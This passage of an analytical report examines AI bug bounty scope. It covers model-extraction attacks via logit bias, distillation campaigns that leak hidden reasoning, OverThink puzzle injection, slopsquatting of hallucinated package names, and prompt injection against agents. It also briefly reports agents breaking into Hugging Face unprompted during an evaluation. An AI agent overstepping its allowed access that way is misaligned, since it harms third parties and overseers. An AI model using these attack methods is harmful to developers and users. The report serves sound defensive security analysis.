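The third row of scores is twice the second row minus the first. Any further prompt would also produce a combination of the first two rows, because every hidden state is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The number of independent rows in a table is called its rank. Here the rank stays at 2 however many prompts the attacker sends, so the hidden dimension must be 2.

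The same calculation works on a real model, but it has to allow for rounding. Computers round the scores, so each new row differs slightly from any combination of the earlier ones, and a strict count of independent rows would keep rising. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the numerical rank. They calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop from large values to the tiny ones that rounding produces.

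They first tried this on open models, whose dimensions anyone can check. Pythia 1.4B has a hidden dimension of 2,048. Each new row of scores added a direction until they had used 2,048 prompts, after which the number of significant directions stopped growing. The method's estimate was within one of the true dimension for five of the six open models. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

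### What the researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

The researchers knew of no commercial service that showed customers the full list of scores. But OpenAI's API reported log probabilities, which are closely related to the scores, for the five most likely tokens. It also let developers raise or lower any token's score. Developers use this feature, called logit bias, to stop a model from using certain words, for example. By combining the two features, the researchers could raise unlikely tokens into the top five and work out their original scores.

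The team, which included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, got OpenAI's permission before attacking five of its models. The table shows what the attack cost.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
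| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the final layer only from ada and babbage, leaving out the other three models to keep their weights secure. They later deleted the data from the attack.

Even for ada and babbage, the recovered layer was not an exact copy. Doubling every number in a model's hidden state and halving every weight in its final layer would leave its scores unchanged, so nobody could use the scores alone to tell the two versions apart. More complicated changes can cancel out in the same way. Apart from this ambiguity, the recovered layer matched the original with an average error below 0.0007.

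The final layer is a small part of a language model. In Llama 7B, one of the open models in the study, it contains about 131 million weights (a hidden dimension of 4,096 times a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), or roughly 2% of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers, because the calculations there are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. An attacker couldn't run a copy of GPT-3.5 with it. The study matters mainly because it showed that ordinary API access could reveal precise facts that OpenAI had kept secret.

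### How OpenAI and Google closed the route

Carlini and colleagues warned every company they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper doesn't specify each company's changes, but says they resembled the defenses it suggested. Those suggestions included removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, adding noise to the scores, and refusing requests that use logit bias and log probabilities together.

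Removing logit bias would hurt developers who rely on it to control a model's output, and adding noise makes the scores less useful to everyone. Refusing requests that combine logit bias with scores is a milder change, but it doesn't stop the attack completely, because the researchers also found a way to recover the scores with logit bias alone, at about ten times the cost. That may be good enough for a company, since the stolen layer has little value.

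This finding is quite unlike a jailbreak because engineers could block the known attack by changing one feature of the API, without retraining the model. It therefore passes the fixability test that OpenAI used in 2023 to exclude jailbreaks. The model calculated its scores correctly and the API reported them as documented, but the API's features revealed too much when combined.

### What the scope rules cover

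Piao and colleagues found that companies whose policies mention model extraction nearly always accept reports of it. But their programs disagree about how much of a model an attacker has to obtain for a report to qualify.

Microsoft defines model theft as the ability to infer or extract a trained model's architecture or weights. It rates the theft Critical if that information is confidential, Important if it belongs to Microsoft's "general" class of data, and Low if it is public. The result must be sufficiently accurate, but Microsoft sets no minimum for how much of the model an attacker must recover. Taken literally, the definition could cover an attack that finds only the hidden dimension, since that is part of the architecture. Microsoft's staff seem unlikely to rate the discovery of one number as highly as the theft of a whole model, and the severity table is only a guideline.

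Google was stricter in 2023. It accepted attacks that extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, and excluded imprecise extraction. Its 2025 program is narrower still, and requires that the attack "exfiltrate complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters", as quoted in VPNHub's *Google launches AI vulnerability reward program*. Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer, so their attack would probably not qualify as model theft under this wording, even though Google considered a similar attack on its own API serious enough to defend against. The review panel could still reward such a report as another kind of security issue.

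Google also pays less for model theft than for many attacks on users. According to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, the maximum is $5,000, a quarter of the top base reward for rogue actions. Gemini's full weights would be worth far more than that to a competitor, but Google may pay so little because it doubts that anyone will extract them through a chat window. A break-in that exposed the weight files would fall under Google's general bounty, because it wouldn't involve interaction with the model.

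The other companies' rules are less specific. Anthropic's bounty covers infrastructure and code, which should include a breach that exposes Claude's weight files. It is less clear whether the bounty covers an attack that calculates weights from Claude's output, because it excludes issues with a model's responses. A researcher would have to argue that the flaw lay in the interface. OpenAI's conventional definition of a vulnerability covers the confidentiality of its systems and data, and the company's cooperation with Carlini and colleagues is good evidence that it takes this kind of extraction seriously. Meta's clause on language models gives leaked training data as its example and does not mention weights. Meta has published the weights of some models, such as Llama 3.1, so an attacker would not need to steal them.

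### Why distillation is a breach of terms

As an example of model theft, Microsoft describes an attacker who uses only a model's answers to create "a functionally equivalent copy". A close enough distillation would fit that description, but most distilled models only approach the original model's performance on certain tasks. Google's 2023 rule excluded such imprecise copies. AI companies deal with distillation mainly through their terms of service.

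Companies commonly distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* calls the method legitimate. Vendors object when competitors distill their models without permission. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*, most providers' terms, including OpenAI's, forbid customers from using distillation to build competing products.

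Contract terms address model copying better than a bounty does because the attacker often has permission to see every answer. Suppose a teacher buys a thousand worked calculus solutions for a class, and a rival company buys the same thousand to train a model. The company has broken a promise about how it would use the answers, but no boundary inside the product has failed.

Training a rival model on a company's output resembles what Google calls an abuse risk, because a company that sells answers can't stop giving them. It can limit accounts, look for suspicious patterns and close offenders' accounts. The company would learn nothing new from a bounty report that someone could train on its output, and a researcher who trained a rival model to prove it would break the company's terms. A report about a way around the company's detection system would be more useful, since engineers could act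 on it.

Companies describe the offense in different ways. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of violating its terms through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini and called it intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. After US agencies warned about distillation that September, China's Ministry of Commerce called it a widely used, neutral technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. The ministry is right about the technique, but its response doesn't address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts.

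### OpenAI's account of a distillation campaign

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI described a campaign that targeted its models' protected reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before giving its final answer. OpenAI hides most of this text from customers. The text is valuable for training a student model because it can contain useful steps that the answer omits.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw a little suspicious activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. At an average of four prompts per user, any one account would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary customer's. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

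OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. OpenAI published no technical evidence for this and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected.

The campaign also exploited a flaw that looks much more like a conventional vulnerability. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to reproduce it in plain text in another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody broke its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations. That is reassuring for customers, but a boundary still failed, because OpenAI meant to keep the reasoning confidential and the operators could read it.

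OpenAI enforced its terms by banning the accounts, tightening its checks on new ones and expanding its monitoring. Separately, it fixed the bug that made encrypted data from one conversation readable in another. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability in August, after the campaign had ended, and OpenAI says the same weakness exists in other companies' models. A report of such a vulnerability belongs in a bounty even if distillation does not, and OpenAI's 2026 bounty for safety and abuse risks covers outputs that reveal proprietary reasoning.

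### How far enforcement can go

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented distillation as a safety issue as well as a commercial one. OpenAI worries that a student model may acquire the original model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The Chinese news report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026) says OpenAI tested this by training copies of the same student model on different material. Students trained on the original model's exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than those trained on the summaries and answers customers normally see. This supports OpenAI's decision to protect the reasoning, though students can still learn a good deal from answers alone.

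OpenAI also made the reasoning harder to extract. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that attacks in OpenAI's internal benchmark succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If the July campaign's 16,000 prompts had succeeded at those rates, the operators would have obtained about 8,640 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 32 from the newer one. Real attacks may succeed more or less often than those in the benchmark, particularly after attackers have had time to adapt.

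Part of this protection is conventional engineering. The API now ties reasoning to the messages that led to it and discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. A classifier also checks whether a model is leaking its reasoning through the instructions it sends to other software. The classifier can miss leaks, while the API check works the same way every time.

Another weakness of account bans is that a suspicious pattern isn't proof. 新智元 reports that OpenAI was closing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026. In *Account Deactivated for "Distillation"* (2026), a post on OpenAI's community forum, one customer complained that OpenAI had closed an account used only for study and everyday work. The customer had appealed on July 8 and had heard nothing three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this ban was a mistake, but some mistakes are likely at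 this scale. Staff who enforce terms have to infer what someone plans to do with a set of answers, whereas bounty staff can reproduce a reported bug before they act on it.

### Making a model think for too long

Hiding a model's reasoning protects OpenAI from imitators but also takes information away from customers. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning text and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. The text would also help them notice an attack that wastes their money.

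Every token takes computing power to produce. A reasoning model may write a few hundred hidden tokens for an easy question and many thousands for a hard one. The model determines the length as it writes, so whoever controls part of the input can influence how much computing power it uses. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone other than the user can do this.

The attacker puts a difficult but harmless puzzle on a web page that a chatbot may consult. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model reads the page, uses thousands of tokens on the puzzle, and then answers the question correctly without mentioning the puzzle. This is an unusual indirect prompt injection because it is designed to leave the answer unchanged. There is nothing forbidden for the user to notice or a content filter to detect.

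The puzzles didn't have to be hard for people to make the models reason at length. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers then refined their puzzles automatically to make the models reason for longer. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the attack increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times. Puzzles in images increased it by at most 2.7 times.

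These figures count tokens, and a user's delay may not grow by exactly the same factor. SQuAD questions are also easy to answer from the passage, so a model normally needs little reasoning and even moderate extra work looks large by comparison. The cost can still be significant. At the price the researchers give for GPT-5.5 Pro, $270 per million output tokens, 21,080 tokens would cost about $5.69, compared with about three cents at GPT-3.5's 2023 price of $1.50 per million.

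A developer can limit the bill by capping how long a model may reason. But the model may then use its whole allowance on the puzzle and never reach the user's question. Kumar and colleagues point out that customers can end up paying for an incomplete or empty response. A cap also cuts short the model's reasoning on legitimate questions that need a lot of thought. The researchers tested several other defenses and found that most were ineffective or made the model worse at its task.

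### Who bears the cost

A security team has to know whose computing power an attack wastes. Three situations are easy to confuse because the model does the same thing in each.

| Situation | Who bears the cost | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| A user makes their own requests run for a long time | The user, or the company if the user has a free or fixed-price plan | Usually none |
| A stranger's text makes a developer's application run for a long time | The developer, if the model's maker charges by the token | A larger bill and slower answers |
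| Long requests delay or stop a service that many people share | The company and its other customers | Some people can't use the service |

The first situation is hardly a security problem, because someone who spends an entire monthly allowance on Sudoku harms only themselves. On a fixed-price plan the company pays for the extra computing, but it has already chosen how much use to allow. If the user found a way to exceed the limit, the flaw would be in how the limit is enforced, which engineers can fix without changing how the model reasons.

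OverThink mainly concerns the second situation. The attacker controls a web page, and the victim is the operator of a chatbot or coding agent that reads it. The model's maker may lose nothing, and if it sells tokens to the operator, an attack that makes the model produce more of them increases its revenue. When the same company makes the model and runs the chatbot for a fixed fee, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, that company bears the cost.

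The third situation is denial of service in the usual sense. Kumar and colleagues note that unusually long responses can make other requests wait in a queue. One long response would hardly affect a large service, but many at once might. Agents could make the problem worse because they may read the same poisoned file repeatedly and reason about it each time.

### What the rules say about denial of service

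Google is the most willing of the five companies to accept denial-of-service reports, provided the attack is persistent and affects other users, but it gives them low priority. VPNHub says Google pays its smallest reward, $100, for cross-user denial of service in its second tier of products.

OverThink would probably not qualify even there, since the model eventually answers and the slowdown ends with the response. A shared document that made Gemini fail every time a colleague opened it would be much more likely to qualify, because the colleague would lose the service until someone removed the document or Google fixed the flaw.

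Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta exclude denial of service from their bounties, and Microsoft's severity classification for AI has no entry for it. An injected puzzle harms someone other than the attacker, but it takes no data and uses nobody's permissions. Because it leaves the output unchanged, it doesn't even fit Microsoft's lowest category of prompt injection, which covers attacks that manipulate the output. OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers covers availability but doesn't promise a reward.

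These exclusions make sense for floods of traffic, because anyone with enough computers can overwhelm a website, and doing so reveals little about how the site works. OverThink is different because a small piece of text causes a disproportionate amount of work. Security researchers have long studied similar flaws in ordinary software, where a carefully chosen input makes a program run extremely slowly. Reports of such attacks can identify a specific weakness, such as an assistant with no limit on how much it reasons about text from strangers. Companies could accept these reports while still refusing to pay for floods.

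### Proving disruption without causing it

Bounty programs generally forbid researchers to disrupt live services, even to demonstrate a vulnerability. Other customers, such as hospitals or businesses, may depend on the same service and haven't agreed to the test, and the researcher can't predict which requests will fail. The company's engineers may also spend hours responding to what looks like a real attack. Microsoft requires anyone who tests its systems to follow its rules of engagement.

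The ban makes it difficult to report attacks in Google's category, because researchers have to show that an attack persistently affects other people without trying it on them. Meta's rule against collecting more private data than necessary causes a similar problem for reports about training data.

Researchers can still gather useful evidence from their own accounts. For an attack like OverThink, they could ask the same question with and without the puzzle and compare the number of tokens billed. Repeating this a few times would establish the increase without noticeably affecting anyone else. To test whether a malicious file can disable another person's assistant, they could share one between two accounts they own. The company's engineers could then estimate the effect on a busy service, or try a larger attack on a private copy of it.

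Tests that need more than this could follow the example of Carlini and colleagues. Their attack required up to tens of millions of queries, so they asked OpenAI for permission and agreed with the company on which models to attack. Few independent researchers have that kind of access, but a bounty could provide it by letting anyone with a credible small demonstration apply for a supervised test.

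## Invented package names and other hallucinations with security consequences

A model can hallucinate what looks like proof of a breach that never happened. Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes one version of this, in which the model "pretends to run arbitrary code provided to it".

When Copilot invents the output of code, there is nothing to fix, just as when ChatGPT invents file listings while playing a computer terminal. But Copilot can also run code in an isolated environment, so a reviewer can't tell from the answer alone whether the code ran. An effect the model can't make up, such as a connection to a server the researcher owns, would be better evidence.

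Amazon gives a more general reason for excluding hallucinations. In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, it says reports of them may have "no clear application security impact". That is true of most false answers, but an invented software package is a harder case because an attacker can publish a real package under the invented name.

### How an invented name becomes an attack

Most software includes packages, which are bundles of code published by other people. Python programmers usually get them from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. A single command downloads a package by name, and installing it can run its code on the programmer's computer. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026).

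If a coding model invents a package name, the installation normally fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But if an attacker has already published malware under that name, the developer installs the malware. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of popular names.

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| An attacker questions a model and collects the package names it invents | The attacker |
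| The attacker publishes malware under one of those names | The attacker, within the registry's rules |
| A developer asks a model for code | The developer |
| The model recommends the invented name | The model's maker, through training |
| The developer or an AI agent installs the package | The developer, or the agent's maker if the agent doesn't ask |
| The malware runs with the developer's access to the computer | The attacker |

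The attacker never breaks into the vendor's systems or contacts the developer. Unlike in an indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't have to influence the model either, because the model makes the mistake on its own.

### How often models invent packages

The attack works only if the attacker can predict which names a model will invent. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) studied this in *We Have a Package for You!*, using 16 models, three from OpenAI and the rest open. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from Stack Overflow questions and from tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from installation commands in the output and asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. Then they checked the names against lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm.

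The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package did not exist. They invented 205,474 different names. On average, OpenAI's models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for the open models. Installation commands appeared in only 7% of the output, so these figures mostly describe the models' answers to questions about packages.

The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name, ten times each, to see whether the names were random. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore register only the names that recur.

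Churilov ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as OpenAI's models in the earlier study. Open models had done much worse than the others in that study, but the one open model Churilov tested did not. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package with one of those names could reach customers of all four companies.

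Churilov originally reported 127 shared names. Some turned out to be correct, because a Python package can be imported under a different name from the one used to install it. Bounty staff would have to rule out the same mistake before accepting a report.

### Whether attackers register the names

In November 2026, Churilov checked 2,282 invented package names against the live registries. Over about six months, someone had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. At least one of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the code in most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to stop attackers from registering the names. Whoever published the malware may not have gotten the name from a model.

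The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries took them down.

According to DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, noticed in January 2026 that AI tools were recommending "react-codeshift", a blend of two real package names. He registered it before an attacker did. Within weeks the name had spread to 237 GitHub repositories as people copied and modified skills, which are reusable instructions for AI agents. Agents tried to install the package, according to npm's records.

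DZone also describes a confirmed malicious package called "unused-imports". This is weaker evidence about hallucinations, because the name shortens a real package's name and people could confuse the two without using a model.

### How the bounty rules apply

A report that a model invents a package name looks out of scope at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both exclude hallucinations. Microsoft's exclusion for pretending to run code doesn't cover such a report, but its prompt injection category doesn't either, because the attacker inserts no instructions. In all three cases, the vendor's systems work as intended and the attacker gains no access to them.

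The victim test, however, suggests that this is a vulnerability, because an outsider attacks a developer who asked an ordinary question and may gain control of the developer's computer. The attacker also plans the harm, unlike when a chatbot invents a phone number that happens to belong to a stranger. Vendors can't always object that the failure is hard to reproduce, since a name that appears in ten out of ten runs is more reliable than many prompt injections.

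Anthropic's bounty rules also exclude "dependency hijacking", which could apply here. They list it separately from hallucinations, among conventional exclusions such as denial of service. Anthropic doesn't define the term, but it usually means getting software to install an attacker's package instead of the intended one. In 2021, the researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated a version of this attack that doesn't involve AI. If a company uses a private package, an outsider can publish one with the same name on a public registry, and the company's tools may install the outsider's version. So even if a researcher convinced Anthropic that an invented package was more than a false answer, the report might still not qualify for a bounty.

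### Replies about invented repositories

No vendor appears to have published a ruling on an invented package name. The nearest examples are vendors' replies to Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), who studied invented GitHub repository addresses and invented agent skill names in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. Users often ask a coding agent to download a project without saying which account hosts it. The model guesses the account, and an attacker can register a wrongly guessed name in advance.

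The researchers put a harmless copy of one popular project at an address that models often guessed, and added malicious instructions only on their own computer. Coding assistants fetched the copy and followed the instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts. The researchers made only 20 attempts per test, all with the same project, so rates for other projects could be very different.

| Company | Reply in 2026 |
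|---|---|
| Anthropic | Out of scope as a hallucination and as dependency hijacking, and because the agents were other companies' products |
| OpenAI | Out of scope unless it has a further, directly verifiable impact on a service the bounty covers |
| GitHub | Not a security risk, because anyone may create a repository under an available name |
| Cursor | Not eligible, because the bounty excludes prompt injections that have the AI run untrusted instructions |
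| Google | Passed to a product team, which would decide whether to fix it |

In their replies, several of these companies put the responsibility on someone else. GitHub attributed the risk to models and agents. Its reply covered only its website, although its own Copilot was among the assistants that fetched the wrong repository. Anthropic pointed out that other companies made the agents. Cursor compared the attack to asking an AI to download an untrusted repository, but the user had asked for a well-known project and the model had picked the wrong address.

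The reasons given in the replies would not all apply to packages. A malicious package can run its own code without giving the model any instructions, so Cursor's exclusion for prompt injection would not apply. Anthropic's objection about other companies' products would not apply if Claude Code installed the package, but its other two reasons still would.

### When an agent installs the package itself

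A developer who types the installation command can look up the package first, but an agent may choose the name and install the package in one step.

Under Anthropic's rules for Claude Code, this is a vulnerability only if the agent bypassed a required approval. The bypass would be a vulnerability even if the package were real. If the user had allowed such commands in advance, Anthropic would probably hold the user responsible. If auto mode's classifier had let the command through, Anthropic's reply to Rehberger suggests it would say the product was working as designed.

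There is a good argument for a stricter rule when an agent installs an invented package without asking. The vendor's product chose the package and installed it, and both decisions led to the harm, while the developer only described a task. Permission to install packages reasonably covers the ones the task needs, but it is hard to argue that it also covers a package that a stranger supplied under a name the model made up.

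Asking the user for approval helps less here than when Gemini is about to open a window, because a request to install a package with a sensible name looks normal, even if someone published the package yesterday. The request would be more useful if it also showed the package's age, publisher and number of downloads.

Agents can install the wrong package even when the model hasn't invented anything. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found unclaimed package names on 120 web domains, in the llms.txt files that companies publish for AI agents to read. The researchers registered a package name from one of these files. In less than an hour, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers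 find* (2026). An exclusion for hallucinations would not cover this, because the mistake was in the documentation. The website's owner can correct the file, but an agent that checked unfamiliar packages before installing them would be safer whether the mistake came from the model or the documentation.

### Repairs outside the model

The simplest check is to look up a package in the registry before recommending or installing it. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names earlier, while the model is writing them. But Spracklen and colleagues warn that checking only whether a name exists stops working once an attacker has registered it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that half of the suspicious names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor imitations of well-known projects. They caught these with a second check, based on the name and the registry's information about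 the package.

Some coding agents already have features that help catch invented package names. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting when AI agents hallucinate malicious packages* describes Claude Code searching the web to confirm that a package is available. OpenAI's Codex CLI runs the code it writes and uses import errors to remove libraries that don't exist. This second method would miss a malicious package, which can install and import without an error.

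Spira and colleagues provide the best evidence that changes to a product can reduce these errors. They compared two versions of Cursor's command-line agent, using the same Google model and project. When asked to download the project, the older version chose a wrong address in at least 65% of runs. The newer version searched for the project first in 95% of runs, and its error rate fell to about 6%. But when the researchers asked the newer version only to print the download command, it rarely searched and was wrong 90% of the time, so a developer who copied the command would still be at risk.

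Registries can help prevent these attacks. npm blocks new names that are too similar to existing ones, according to Aikido's *Slopsquatting AI package hallucination attacks*. This may already stop some attacks, since 54 of Churilov's 104 shared names differ from a real package's name by a single character. PyPI also prohibits some names, but its security team told Churilov that outsiders could still register 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the list. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) notes that registries log requests for packages that don't exist, which could help them find the names that most need protection.

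These are ordinary software changes, so the fixability argument gives a vendor little reason to reject every report on the subject. A list of names that a model invents is mainly useful to the registries and to the people who train the model. But if a report shows that an agent installs day-old packages from unknown publishers without telling the user, the agent's engineers could add the missing check without retraining the model.

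## OpenAI's 2026 bounty for safety and abuse risks

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for issues that pose a real risk of abuse or harm "even if they don’t meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Under its original bounty, a problem with a model's output qualified only if it had a security impact on one of OpenAI's own services. That left little room for cases such as a coding agent installing a stranger's malware, which can do a lot of damage even if nobody has broken into its maker's systems.

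The program has three groups. The last column of the table follows from OpenAI's descriptions and is not part of its rules.

| Group | What qualifies | Who is likely to be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent risks | A stranger's text hijacks a user's agent, an agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's website at scale, or an agent takes another action that could cause material harm | The user, OpenAI or someone else the action affects |
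| Proprietary information | A model's output reveals protected information about its reasoning, or a flaw exposes other OpenAI secrets | OpenAI |
| Account and platform integrity | Someone gets around limits on automated use, makes an account look more trustworthy than it is, or evades a suspension or ban | OpenAI, and anyone a banned user goes on to harm |

The third group has little to do with language models, since any website can have a flaw in the system that detects automated sign-ups. So OpenAI's two bounties don't divide neatly into software and model behavior. The safety program is closer to Google's old category of abuse risks, with agents added.

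The program covers agents that act for a user or see data as the user would. SecurityWeek lists the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. The program also covers connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use other software such as email, databases or file storage. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that OpenAI wants to hear about MCP flaws that let someone reach data without authorization or act under another person's account.

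Anyone who tests these connections must also follow the other companies' terms, because OpenAI can authorize attacks on its own products but not on someone else's email service. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that any victim account must be a test account the researcher owns.

### Prompt injection under a safety label

The most surprising entry in OpenAI's safety program is third-party prompt injection, OpenAI's name for indirect prompt injection. Microsoft rates such an attack Critical if it steals someone's data without the user clicking anything, and itassigned a CVE number to one such attack, EchoLeak. If a stranger's web page makes Atlas reveal a user's email, that is also a failure of confidentiality under the definition in OpenAI's own CVE policy.

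In 2025, OpenAI already offered rewards for prompt injections that could expose a user's data. The 2026 rules also cover attacks that trick an agent into a harmful action. OpenAI's test attack, which got Atlas to send a resignation letter, would fit this wording even though the letter revealed no secret.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it classifies these attacks as safety issues. One likely reason is that the people who train the agents do much of the repair work, as they did after OpenAI's own attacks on Atlas. If so, the label depends more on who will handle the report than on the kind of flaw. OpenAI's phrase "even if" also means the program can cover findings that would meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, so a reward from the safety program doesn't mean that OpenAI has decided the attack isn't one.

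### What a 50% success rate means in practice

To qualify, a hijacking attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI's announcement sets no minimum number of attempts, and a small test gives only a rough estimate of how often an attack works.

Suppose a researcher tries an attack ten times and it succeeds five times. The observed success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%.

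The next table gives the chance that an attack will appear to meet the threshold, assuming the attempts are independent and the product doesn't change during the test.

| True success rate | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 | Chance of at least 50 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Less than 0.01% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

With ten attempts, an attack that falls well short of the rule will often pass, and one that meets it will sometimes fail. An attack that works exactly half the time has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. A researcher would need nine successes in ten to show with reasonable confidence that the true rate is above 50%. An attack that works half the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least eight times, but only about a 1% chance of succeeding at least nine times.

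Researchers can also mislead themselves by repeating the test. If the true rate is 30%, someone who runs five sets of ten attempts has a 56% chance that at least one set will reach five successes (1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56). Reporting only the best set would make a weak attack look eligible. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the number of attempts beforehand and reporting all of them. The report should also date the attempts, because OpenAI may update the agent before running its own test.

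OpenAI's staff should therefore run more attempts on a borderline report rather than reject it because the first few fail. Each attempt may take an agent several minutes, but running a hundred would be a small burden compared with leaving the agent open to a serious hijacking attack.

### Harmful actions with no attacker

OpenAI's agent group includes a category with no close equivalent in the other companies' bounties. A report can qualify if an agent "performs some potentially harmful action not listed above" and the harm is plausible and material. This wording doesn't mention an attacker, whereas Google's definition of a rogue action requires an attack.

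For example, a user might ask an agent to remove duplicate files from a shared folder, and the agent might delete a colleague's only copy of a contract. The deletion could fit OpenAI's category if the loss was serious enough, even though nobody planted an instruction and the agent had permission to delete files. A minor mistake, such as a badly worded calendar entry, would not fit the category.

According to the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 without an outside attacker directing them.

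However, OpenAI's general rules fit this category poorly. According to ITPro, a qualifying issue must be a fault in the design or implementation of an active product that an attacker can abuse to cause material harm. If that condition applies to every report, an agent's unprompted mistake would not qualify, and the category would cover only unusual kinds of attack. The mistake could qualify if the category's more specific wording takes priority over the general rules. OpenAI has not published an example that settles this.

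A researcher can reduce the risk of rejection by looking for a way someone could exploit the mistake. If the agent deletes any file whose name resembles another file's, a malicious colleague could name a file so that the agent deletes the contract. The report would then satisfy both rules, though the agent might be just as dangerous without the malicious colleague.

Reproducibility is a harder problem. ITPro reports that issues must be consistently reproducible, but agents' most worrying mistakes may be rare. If an agent deleted the wrong file in one out of every 1,000 cleanup tasks, a researcher who ran 100 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. Over a million tasks, the agent would delete the wrong file about 1,000 times. OpenAI can search its own records, so it can find such failures more easily than an outsider can. The bounty is therefore better suited to mistakes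 that a particular situation reliably triggers.

### Protected reasoning and evaded bans

In the second group, OpenAI rewards reports of model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning. OpenAI gives more weight to protecting its own secrets than Microsoft, which won't pay for a leaked system prompt. The distillation campaign of July 2026 is a good reason to do so.

As with leaked training data, an outsider can't easily rule out that the model invented the text, but OpenAI can check it against the reasoning the model produced. A researcher therefore has to supply a convincing, repeatable example and leave the final proof to OpenAI.

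Account and platform integrity covers the systems OpenAI uses to enforce its rules. Quinn mentions ways to break rate limits and create accounts in bulk. These flaws may not expose anyone's data. Someone who evades a ban by opening a new account gets the same ChatGPT as any other customer, but OpenAI can no longer keep out a person it has already caught. The distillation campaign involved thousands of accounts, so a reliable way around these controls could be more useful to an attacker than one stolen conversation.

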